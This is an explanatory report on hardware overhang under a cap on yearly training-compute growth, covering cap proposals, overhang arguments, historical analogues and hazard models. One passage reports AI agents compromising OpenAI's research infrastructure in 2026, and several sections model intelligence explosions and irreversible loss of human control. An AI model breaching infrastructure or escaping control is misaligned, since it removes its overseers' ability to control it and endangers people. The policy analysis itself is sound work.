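# Hardware overhang under a cap on training-compute growth

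## What a training-compute growth cap leaves free to grow

A growth cap on training compute limits how much larger the biggest permitted AI training run may be each year than the year before. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to produce a model. People who favour such a cap want to slow the arrival of more capable AI systems without halting it, so that safety research and government have time to keep up. The cap restricts training runs but not chip purchases, so a company may still buy as many chips as it can afford for running the models it already has. Many of the chips that run a model can also help to train one. Hardware overhang, in the sense most relevant here, is the amount by which existing chips could enlarge the biggest training run if a government lifted the cap or somebody evaded it.

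### Training, inference and two units

Developers first train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months on a very large body of data. They then run the finished model to answer questions or do work, which is called inference. Both training and inference require calculations, which are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is the number of calculations per second, a measure of how fast a chip, or a building full of chips, can work. A growth cap is set in FLOP, so it does not directly limit the FLOP/s that developers add by buying chips.

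The chip stock is all installed AI chips, whatever their use. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, about 10^15 FLOP/s. The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents for about 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at 40 percent of full speed (an assumption for illustration). A million H100-equivalents at the same 40 percent would finish in about 29 days. So a company with more chips can finish a run of the permitted size sooner, and the cap doesn't stop it from owning far more chips than the run needs.

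How much else can grow under the cap depends on what the rule counts as training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute to trigger regulation, recommends counting only pre-training, the large initial run. That run fits the known statistical relation between compute and performance, and regulators would not have to measure again after every later adjustment. But a growth cap drawn that way would leave out later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks), and it would restrain less as developers put more compute into them.

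### A cap, a ceiling and a pause

If the largest permitted training run starts at C and may grow by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years is C × g^t. With a starting run of 10^27 FLOP and growth capped at 1.5 times a year, the limit after three years is about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the actual growth of training compute at about 4 times a year as of 2024, which would multiply the starting run by 64 in three years. The table gives run sizes in units of 10^27 FLOP.

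| Years after the start | Growth cap, 1.5 times a year | Fixed ceiling | No limit, 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 64 |

A fixed ceiling is the case where g equals 1. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contains a draft of one, a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Every addition to the chip stock then widens the gap between what the chips could do and what the law allows. If the cap rises instead, the gap widens only when the stock grows faster than the cap, and a high enough cap would produce no gap.

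A full pause goes further than either. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the scenario people usually have in mind when they worry about overhang, in which a government bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban completely. Because hardware has improved in the meantime, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and a period of extremely rapid growth follows. Under a growth cap, developers keep making somewhat larger runs every year, and the cap need not have an end date when all the held-back growth can happen at once. Arguments about a pause therefore need some adjustment before they apply to a growth cap.

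### Three meanings of "overhang"

The term "hardware overhang" is older than the idea of capping training runs. In October 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk on what would follow if software, not hardware, were the main obstacle to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) argued that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will run near the limit of the computing power its builders can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough, while researchers look for the missing insights. Once they find them, they will have a hardware overhang and can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster or bigger versions. Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough would be much sharper than an early one.

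Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar point in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, and Nick Bostrom included the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) used the term "computing overhang" for the large amount of cheap computing power that might already be available when somebody worked out the software. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives nearly the same definition.

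One objection to this early picture is that researchers do not leave useful hardware idle. A promising design would get more chips long before it was nearly finished, and its builders would run into hardware limits on the way. Developers have since rapidly scaled up what worked, which supports the objection. A growth cap would bring back the worry about overhang in another form, because developers would know how to use the extra hardware but the law would forbid it.

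"Overhang" can also mean the gap between the hardware needed to train a model and the hardware needed to run it. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's September 2023 AI Impacts post, *Cruxes for overhang*, guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that about 8 would be enough to run it. The commenter expected the gap to grow, because a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train, since it also needs more data, but only three times as much to run. An overhang in this sense means that a developer that has just finished a training run owns enough hardware to run a great many copies of the model. AI Impacts replied that small changes in the mismatch should not affect many decisions, and that the absolute cost of inference matters more.

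By 2023 the term was causing enough confusion that *Taboo “compute overhang”* advised people to drop it or define it every time. When its author asked friends what it meant, they gave different answers. The post's candidate for a standard definition was the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts adopted roughly that sense and suggested measuring it in orders of magnitude. From here on, this report mainly uses "hardware overhang" in that sense.

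The overhang ratio is the largest run that the chip stock could support, if the same share of the stock went to training as before the cap, divided by the largest run that the cap permits. For runs of equal length, the ratio starts at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the chip stock doubled every year. After three years the stock would be 8 times as large and the permitted run 3.4 times as large, giving a ratio of about 2.4. A developer that also moved chips from inference to training could exceed this figure, because the ratio holds the training share fixed.

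### Who has proposed limiting the rate of growth

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced AI efforts might at some point need to agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, instead suggested an agreement to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier. It named no rate and offered the agreement as one possible form of coordination, alongside a joint project set up by major governments. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a cap on capability growth would restrict those gains, while a cap on compute growth would not.

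That spring, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that humanity hold the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. It credited the 0.2 figure to the researcher Jaime Sevilla. Growth at that rate is 58 percent a year, which means doubling every 18 months and increasing by a factor of 100 every decade. The post put the actual trend at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a little over 3 times. Under its formula, the largest permitted run in year Y is 10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been permitted until 2029, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would not be permitted until 2037.

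The proposal was modeled on the 2°C climate target, a shared goal with no policy attached for reaching it. The starting point was deliberately early, because if the limit started from the level at the time of negotiation, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by stalling. A commenter replied that a ceiling below what already existed was much less likely to be adopted, since everyone without their own GPT-4-level model would be agreeing to second-class status for six years.

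*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also suggested a broader measure than pre-training FLOP, called the "effective training footprint". It includes the compute behind any earlier model that a developer builds on. It also adjusts for algorithms, so a method that halves the FLOP needed for a given score doubles the footprint of every model that uses it. A limit on this measure would cover fine-tuning and algorithmic progress, but not inference or the chips bought for it.

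One reader of the post wanted the limit set slightly above Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, arguing that a slower limit would permanently leave a large overhang and make it fairly easy for someone to rush ahead. Another reader pointed out that the cap, a doubling every 18 months or about 58 percent a year, is already faster than that. But Moore's law doesn't account for how many chips companies buy, and the first reader had also observed that AI was taking a rising share of the world's spending on computing. The cap can therefore outpace the improvement of chips and still fall behind the growth of the chip stock.

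At AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman reached a similar position from a different starting point, a concern about what happens when a fixed ceiling expires. He suggested a gradually rising ceiling, or safety audits of training runs, instead of a ceiling that ends after a while.

No government appears to have adopted a rule of this kind. Lawmakers have so far used compute thresholds to help decide which models bring duties such as reporting or safety testing. A developer that accepts the duties may train a model as far above the threshold as it likes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the main examples: President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and California's SB 1047. President Trump later revoked the order, and California's governor vetoed the bill after the legislature passed it.

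### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026 a report by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Soon afterwards, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

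A slowdown of this sort need not be a growth cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a response to the letter, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created. None of its four options for US regulation is a yearly limit on training compute. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute on inference for outside customers. Frontier training would stop, but every chip would keep running and earning revenue. AI Futures Project concedes that companies might use the time to stockpile data for later training, and that engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

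Investors did not expect the September calls to reduce chip purchases by much. In The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*, Billy Leung of the fund company Global X said that the chief executives' agreement would not really change spending on chips, power and infrastructure. This is weak evidence, because it is market opinion from the week of the announcement and fund managers have money at stake. OpenAI's restrictions on its own work are a small example pointing the same way. The company imposed them in July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and again in August, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company's chart of the result showed that the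 compute had "moved rather than stopped".

If chip purchases continue under a growth cap, will the accumulated stock cause a sudden jump in AI capability once the cap ends or somebody breaks it? Should governments limit the stock itself by capping total computing power, installed chips or chip production?

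## The case that unused hardware makes a cap dangerous

Opponents of an AI pause argue that restricting training could leave the world worse off than doing nothing, because developers would later catch up all at once. They made the argument most fully in 2023, against proposals that would have limited researchers to models about as capable as GPT-4. Some steps of the argument apply to a growth cap better than others.

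### From a growing chip stock to a sudden jump

The argument's first premise is that hardware keeps improving while the restriction lasts. Most of the 2023 proposals did not restrict chip research, partly because the same processors have many other uses, from consumer electronics to scientific computing. The price-performance of graphics processors (the amount of computing a dollar buys) doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

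These figures are less alarming for a growth cap, which can rise faster than chips improve. Doubling every 2.5 years means growing by only about 32 percent a year. Companies would also have to spend about 14 percent more on chips each year for their purchases of computing power to keep pace with a cap that rises 1.5-fold a year.

Next, the restriction ends, probably in a disorderly way. If some countries stay outside a pause, their developers keep advancing, and the countries inside face growing pressure to drop it quickly. Opponents of a pause doubt that governments would manage a careful phase-out under that pressure. Even a careful phase-out would let the hardware available for training grow faster than it would have without a pause.

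Developers can then make a training run much larger than the last one. After a growth cap, the size of the jump depends on the overhang ratio. In the earlier example, the chip stock doubled every year for three years and the ratio was 2.4, which is less than the fourfold growth developers were achieving in an ordinary year. If the stock tripled every year for five years under the same cap, the ratio would be 32.

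The last step in the argument is that a pause would hamper alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This research relies on trying a method on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and a pause would confine researchers to the models they already have. Opponents of a pause point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, which opponents think produced little of use. When the pause ended, researchers would suddenly face a far more capable system, and they would have no experience of anything in between and less time to find its faults. Some opponents think almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment would come from such fast jumps.

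They also expect progress to be gradual if nobody interferes, because each further gain in capability takes a larger increase in compute. But those diminishing returns would also shrink the jump in capability after a pause, so a large jump would require an increase in compute big enough to overcome them. Under a growth cap, researchers would still get a somewhat stronger model every year and would miss only the models between the last permitted run and the first unrestricted one.

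### The preference for an early, slow takeoff

OpenAI used the same idea in 2023 as a reason to want advanced AI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is generally smarter than humans, and takeoff is the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. In a further passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and take off slowly, and expected an early arrival to make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". The OpenAI document also raised a possible limit on training compute, although its concern about overhang is a reason to fear such a limit.

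*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies this reasoning to regulation and says that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers then have powerful systems to study. On this view, a cap that delayed takeoff by five years but made it much faster could do more harm than good.

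One reader of Altman's statement thought he had the overhang backwards, and that early AGI would leave more room to scale up afterwards because developers would not yet have spent nearly as much on training as they could. The disagreement is partly about whether overhang means chips that already exist or money that could still buy more. A growth cap mostly lets existing chips accumulate. Another reader found Altman's later fundraising for chip manufacturing hard to reconcile with a worry about too much compute, but that objection concerns his motives and doesn't affect the argument.

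### Three pools of improvement

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* turns the worry into a small mathematical model. It treats capability as the sum of three logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Investment is the money spent on training, hardware efficiency is the FLOP a dollar buys, and software efficiency is the capability developers get from each FLOP. Each has a fixed pool of possible improvement, which developers gradually use up. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a set level, equivalent to 10^36 FLOP, and ends when all three pools are empty. The speed at the start of takeoff is the sum of three terms, one for each pool. Each term is the pool's size multiplied by the fraction still left and by the rate at which developers are using it.

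Takeoff starts at a set level of capability, so developers who have used less of one pool by then must have used more of another. If a pause stops research on algorithms, the software pool will be fuller when capability reaches that level than it would have been without the pause. Takeoff will then be faster, because software is also the pool that empties fastest, since AI researchers can improve code without waiting for factories or data centers. The pools drain both before and during takeoff, so in the model this effect does not depend on a restriction ending suddenly.

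Three of the model's constants are largely arbitrary. One sets how fast the pools drain before takeoff, and its value was chosen so that takeoff begins around 2040. Another makes the pools drain 100 times faster once takeoff starts. The third scales the software rate so that the effect of running many AI researchers roughly cancels out in the central scenario. With these values, tripling the rate at which developers use the investment pool before takeoff raised the maximum speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. When the model included the extra AI researchers that a bigger training cluster can run, the maximum rose from 24 to 52. The post describes these numbers as illustrative and puts more weight on the relative increase.

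Changing the first constant moves the date of takeoff and changes its speed in proportion, because the model sets the later rate at 100 times the earlier one. Changing the factor of 100 also scales every speed equally, so neither constant affects any comparison between two scenarios. Both changes leave the direction of the result the same, as long as software remains the fastest pool to empty. Whether the increase is 10 percent or more than double depends on the assumed effect of the AI researchers.

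For a growth cap, though, this result initially suggests the opposite. A cap on training compute limits investment in training but not algorithm research, so developers would reach the threshold with more of the software pool already used up, and the takeoff would be slower. The model's warning applies to a ban on algorithm research or a rush of early spending on training.

The chip stock could reverse this. The model assumes a 10-month delay for the investment pool, mainly because companies have to build a new supercomputer before they can train on it. A company that already had the chips for inference could skip much of that wait. If the delay fell to one month, the investment pool would drain ten times as fast under the formula. A commenter also pointed out that the pool should not be fixed, because the stock of chips outside the largest training run doubles every couple of years as production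 grows. A growth cap would give that stock more time to grow.

### Many copies from the first day

A large inference stock could produce a second kind of jump without anybody breaking the cap. When a company finishes training a model, it can run copies on all its chips, including those that took no part in the training. A rough formula for the number of copies is:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

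Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on a cluster of about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can produce roughly 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second with a model of that size. If each copy of the model produces 40 tokens a second, the training cluster can run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40, or about 1.2 million, copies at once. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could run 50 million. If a larger model needed 100 times as much computing per token, that company could still run 500,000 copies.

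These figures are upper estimates for short tasks. Each copy needs its own working memory for its task, and on long tasks a chip can run out of memory well before it reaches its top speed. By one rough estimate, a million copies would need almost a million chips if working memory filled half of the memory in use. The Meta cluster would then run tens of thousands of copies rather than 1.2 million.

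When a company releases a new model, its copies usually replace those of the previous model, so the number of copies alone does not cause a jump. The number matters when a model can do something important for the first time, such as carry out AI research without much human help. The company would then gain the equivalent of an enormous research staff almost overnight. A growth cap delays such a model, as intended, but the delay also gives companies time to install more chips to run it on.

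The three-pool model includes a version of this effect. It assumes that when a developer spends 100 times as much on training, the AI model becomes about ten times larger and is trained on about ten times as much data. With training time unchanged, the bigger cluster can run about ten times as many copies of the finished model. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also assumes that 100 times as many copies produce only ten times as much research, because they are clones of one another. The tenfold increase in copies therefore speeds up research about 3.2 times. Under a growth cap, extra inference chips would not make the model any larger, so a hundredfold increase in chips would give a hundred times as many copies and, on the same assumption, ten times as much research.

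That assumption may be generous. Identical copies could share the same blind spots, and many mediocre researchers may not achieve what one brilliant researcher could. AI research also needs experiments, which run on the same chips, so a company that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left for their experiments.

### The warnings of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wants to slow AI down, warned in its proposals for regulating US developers that an international agreement could leave a large amount of compute that nobody was using to improve AI, which "could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves". The group thought this mattered less if only the United States slowed down. It thought China would catch up in about a year if American developers stopped, so the restriction could not last long enough for as many unused chips to build up.

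Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies the danger in response to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 while the chip stock kept growing, by about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The feared outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors' software faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

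The five-for-ten figure is a judgment, and the whole calculation depends on it. At that rate, a chip stock that doubled every year for three years, and so grew eightfold, would make the explosion about 4.3 times as fast, so a year's progress would take roughly 12 weeks. Plan A would also build up a second reserve, of unused algorithms. Companies could keep inventing algorithms but could not use the ones that an international body considered too dangerous, and anyone who broke the agreement could start using them all at once. A growth cap that did not restrict algorithms would not create that reserve.

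Forethought adds that a large chip stock could cause an agreement to fail. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a week, every other project would have a reason to get there first. As chips spread, more companies and countries would be able to try.

How much the extra chips add to the risk depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly raise the danger. But suppose that without the agreement, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction would have been 10 percent. The extra chips could then raise the risk by causing an explosion.

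Bostrom also warns about overhang in his work on the best timing for superintelligence. In his account, hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, and lifting it sets off explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress, with people having had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no government can control them. He lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire and does not estimate how likely it is. He still thinks a pause of months or a few years could be worthwhile once the technology for AGI exists. A pause that short leaves little time for chips to accumulate.

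### What the argument assumes

A growth cap can produce a dangerous jump in training only if three conditions hold: the chip stock far outgrows the permitted run, developers can switch inference chips to training before anyone can stop them, and the larger run makes the model much more capable. If any of these fails, a company with a large stock of chips still cannot quickly use it to produce a much better model. The many-copies argument can hold without these conditions, provided that a permitted model can do valuable research and that research speeds up when a very large number of copies work on it together.

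For unused hardware to be dangerous, the cap must also end suddenly, or somebody must evade it. A commenter on the three-pool model noted that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only when nobody controls it. A government that can enforce a cap could also raise it slowly. But it might lose that power entirely, as in the collapsed agreement that the AI Futures Project fears, and then it could not slow any takeoff that followed.

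Finally, the argument requires a fast catch-up to be more dangerous than slower progress to the same level of capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each month spent with a model of a given capability from the danger of each advance to a stronger model, which does not depend on how fast developers make it. On that accounting, a faster catch-up adds danger only if the monthly danger rises more than in proportion to speed, for instance because researchers have less time to find faults. If progress is ten times as fast and the monthly danger is ten times as high, the total over those months is unchanged, because the period is a tenth as long. If the monthly danger rises a hundredfold, the total is ten times as large. The safety work done during the years under the cap would then have to cut the danger by more than a factor of ten for the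 delay to have been worth it.

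## The case that the jump would be small or worth accepting

A restriction on AI could lead to a fast catch-up and still be worth having. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, separates two claims that people often conflate. One is that a pause does net harm, because the harm from the overhang outweighs the benefit of the delay. The other is only that a pause helps less than a naive estimate suggests.

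Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in 2032 without a cap and in 2035 with one, but the cap collapses early and the capability arrives in 2033. The cap has still delayed it by a year. Anyone who calls the cap a net harm has to show that the rush in 2033 did more damage than the extra year prevented. The essay puts the burden of proof on that side because the argument requires a side effect of the delay to outweigh the delay itself.

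Much depends on how long developers take to use up the overhang. Many people who worry about overhang expect most useful alignment work to happen in the last few years before superintelligence, when researchers have strong models to study. If developers need two years to exploit the accumulated hardware, researchers get about as much time with those models as they would have had anyway, only later. If the catch-up takes months, they lose time. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because progress also needs research, infrastructure and trained people. Some of that work has to happen in sequence, and a pause would reduce investment in all of it.

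This reply is weaker against a growth cap, under which companies would keep building data centers for inference and keep hiring. One critic of the essay estimated the jump that might follow if a three-year pause stopped only the largest training runs. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times as much computing per dollar. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to spend would double every year, for a factor of eight. Multiplied together, these give an effective increase of about 32,000 times.

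Most of this figure disappears under a growth cap. Developers would use better algorithms as they found them, so those would not add to the jump, which leaves a factor of 512. The permitted run, growing 1.5-fold a year, would be 3.4 times larger by then, which leaves about 150. The figure also assumes very rapid progress in chips, with price-performance improving 64-fold in three years. At the historical rate for graphics processors, it would improve 2.3-fold, and the remaining jump would be about 5.

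### The search for overhang in other technologies

If hardware overhang is a general danger of restricting a technology, there should be past examples of it. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for some in late 2023 and concluded that there were none.

He used two collections of historical data. One has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies of record performance on measures such as speed or energy. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend that stopped, then grew very fast and returned to its old path. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the stop and whether a better input, such as a stronger engine, had caused the catch-up. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed again.

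The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Engines had improved greatly by then, but jet engines went to military aircraft first, and private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and progress was extremely fast for two years. The record did not quite return to its old trend before it stalled again. Few people were trying to break it, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger thought that with more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother. Under a growth cap, companies would not have to wait for the input, because they would already own the chips.

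Fiber-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, but no outside restriction caused the pause in their progress. The pause came because the fourth generation of the technology needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, because physicists exhausted one design and invented another, not because of an outside restriction.

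Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is an example of a ban that ended. Industry became more efficient during those years and other countries went on making alcohol, so producers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in prices. He also pointed to nuclear power, where regulation drove up construction costs after the 1960s. Advocates of deregulation hope to bring costs back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to drop at once to where the earlier downward trend would have led by now.

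Most of the several hundred graphs cannot be used to test the idea of an overhang. A technology can show an overhang, or fail to show one, only if something external held it back while its main input kept improving. Heninger discusses very few such technologies, and the best documented one showed a partial jump.

Readers later suggested the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as another candidate. The Washington Naval Treaty nearly stopped the building of new battleships until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, the strength of the US carrier fleet then grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found figures on total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power. A naval-history blogger convinced him that the figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. The blogger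 also argued that the United States built so many carriers because of the war, and would not have had them in 1945 without it, even if there had never been a treaty. The evidence is probably too unclear to support either side.

A better point from the same discussion was that a held-back technology can jump without returning to its old trend, and that the speed of the jump is what matters for safety. Heninger may therefore have used too strict a test by looking for a full return to trend.

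Another reader of the AI Impacts study objected that AI is a special case. In many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, so nothing accumulates. In AI the bottleneck may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper even if nobody trains frontier models. This objection seems right but incomplete, and it applies with more force to a growth cap. Heninger had already argued that AI companies buy a large share of AI chips, so restricting AI would slow the chips' improvement. That argument leaves open how much a growth cap would reduce demand for chips.

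His other explanations are political and economic. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and the strict guidelines that replaced it a year later were never fully relaxed. Bans also drive away investors and students, and skilled people are slow to return. A growth cap would do less of this damage, since frontier companies could keep earning money from their existing models. Heninger still thought overhang was plausible enough to worry about, but he thought it more likely that progress would resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if the ban ended at all.

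### Setting the limit higher

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* lists many objections to a pause besides overhang. Developers might set up illegal labs or move to countries outside the agreement. Those countries would try to overtake the ones that had paused. The pause would get harder to enforce every year as hardware got cheaper, and political parties would fight over when to lift it.

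Zach Stein-Perlman replied that several of these objections apply to a low ceiling but not to a high one. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10^30 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, well below what GPT-4 used, would be easy to evade and would let other countries catch up. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would still delay powerful AI, and few actors could afford to break it. The remaining jump to 10^30 FLOP would also be smaller, a factor of 100 instead of ten million.

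Nobody knows how much compute powerful AI will need, so Stein-Perlman preferred a rule that would still work if the guess were wrong. One example was a growth cap that started at about 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and doubled every year. The cap would reach 10^28 FLOP in about 2030 and 10^30 in about 2037, so in his example it would delay a run of that size by roughly seven years. Better algorithms would shorten the delay.

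The reply does not answer some of Belrose's objections. Stein-Perlman agreed that a sudden reversal was a major risk of any pause. Another participant suggested that a developer could get around a high ceiling by training dozens of specialized models, each just under the limit, and connecting them into one system. One reply proposed allowing each developer only about one run a year close to the limit. The participant who had raised the problem doubted that governments would audit their own secret laboratories, which a higher ceiling would not fix.

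### How a catch-up could lower the total risk

The economist Gan has a model in which a fast catch-up can be beneficial. Both sides have so far assumed that it is harmful and argued about how much harm it would do.

The model follows one company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months without regulation. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which can happen in two ways.

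- State hazard, h(F), is the risk per month of having a model of capability F in the world. The longer people use the model, the more chances it has to cause a disaster.
- Step hazard, k(F), is the risk per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet.

If v is the speed of progress, the risk in any month is

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

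where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of about 0.69 to S halves the risk. Adding up the monthly risks gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.386 corresponds to 75 percent.

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. Total step hazard does not depend on speed, but state hazard builds up for as long as the company stays at each level. Going more slowly then adds risk and brings no benefit.

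The company's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. This allows what Gan calls a replay. The speed of research depends on the model's current capability and on the compute spent on research. On the original path the company spends half of its compute on research. At month u that is ½ × K(u), where K(u) is its total compute. A company that starts a year late reaches the same stage at month u + 12, when it has 4 × K(u). To match the original amount it needs a share s such that

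s × 4 × K(u) = ½ × K(u), so s = 1/8

The late company uses one eighth of its compute to repeat the original path exactly, a year behind at every stage. The other three eighths that used to go to research are free for something else.

In the most cautious version, the company spends the year doing only safety research and then puts all its spare compute into safety during the replay. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 2 percent. At 69 percent of that productivity, it still falls to 8 percent. The growing chip stock makes this possible, but somebody has to make sure that the company uses the extra chips for safety, because in a race it would have a strong incentive to use them to go faster.

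The case closest to the overhang worry is the one where it does go faster. The company stops for 12 months at the start, safety research achieves nothing, and afterwards the company again spends half of its now much larger compute on research. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a company with four times the compute moves twice as fast. If the company would have reached some level in month t without the pause, it now reaches it in month p, where

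2^(p/12) = 2^(t/12) + 1

The final level, due in month 18, arrives in month 23.2. The company has made up nearly seven of the twelve months it lost.

During the twelve-month pause, the world is exposed to the weakest model of the period, whose state hazard of 0.00235 a month adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. The company then catches up, passing more quickly through every later level, including the most dangerous ones, which subtracts 0.201. Because of this catch-up, the pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, even without any advance in safety.

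Pausing later is riskier because the company has a more dangerous model during the pause, while the faster progress reduces risk by about the same amount whatever the date. By month 12.8, the model's monthly state hazard is nearly ten times what it was at the start, and waiting adds as much risk as the faster progress removes. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

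### How far to trust the result

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from data, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. Other forecasters put the danger much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure reduces the harm from waiting and the benefit from the catch-up in the same proportion, so the net benefit is smaller but the turning point stays at month 12.8. If the unrestricted period lasts 36 months, an early pause lowers the probability by 2.3 points instead of 4.7, and pauses help until month 30.

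The result depends more on when the danger comes. In the scenario, three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months. An early pause therefore adds time at the less dangerous levels and reduces time at the more dangerous ones. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would add risk by lengthening the dangerous period from 18 months to 23.2.

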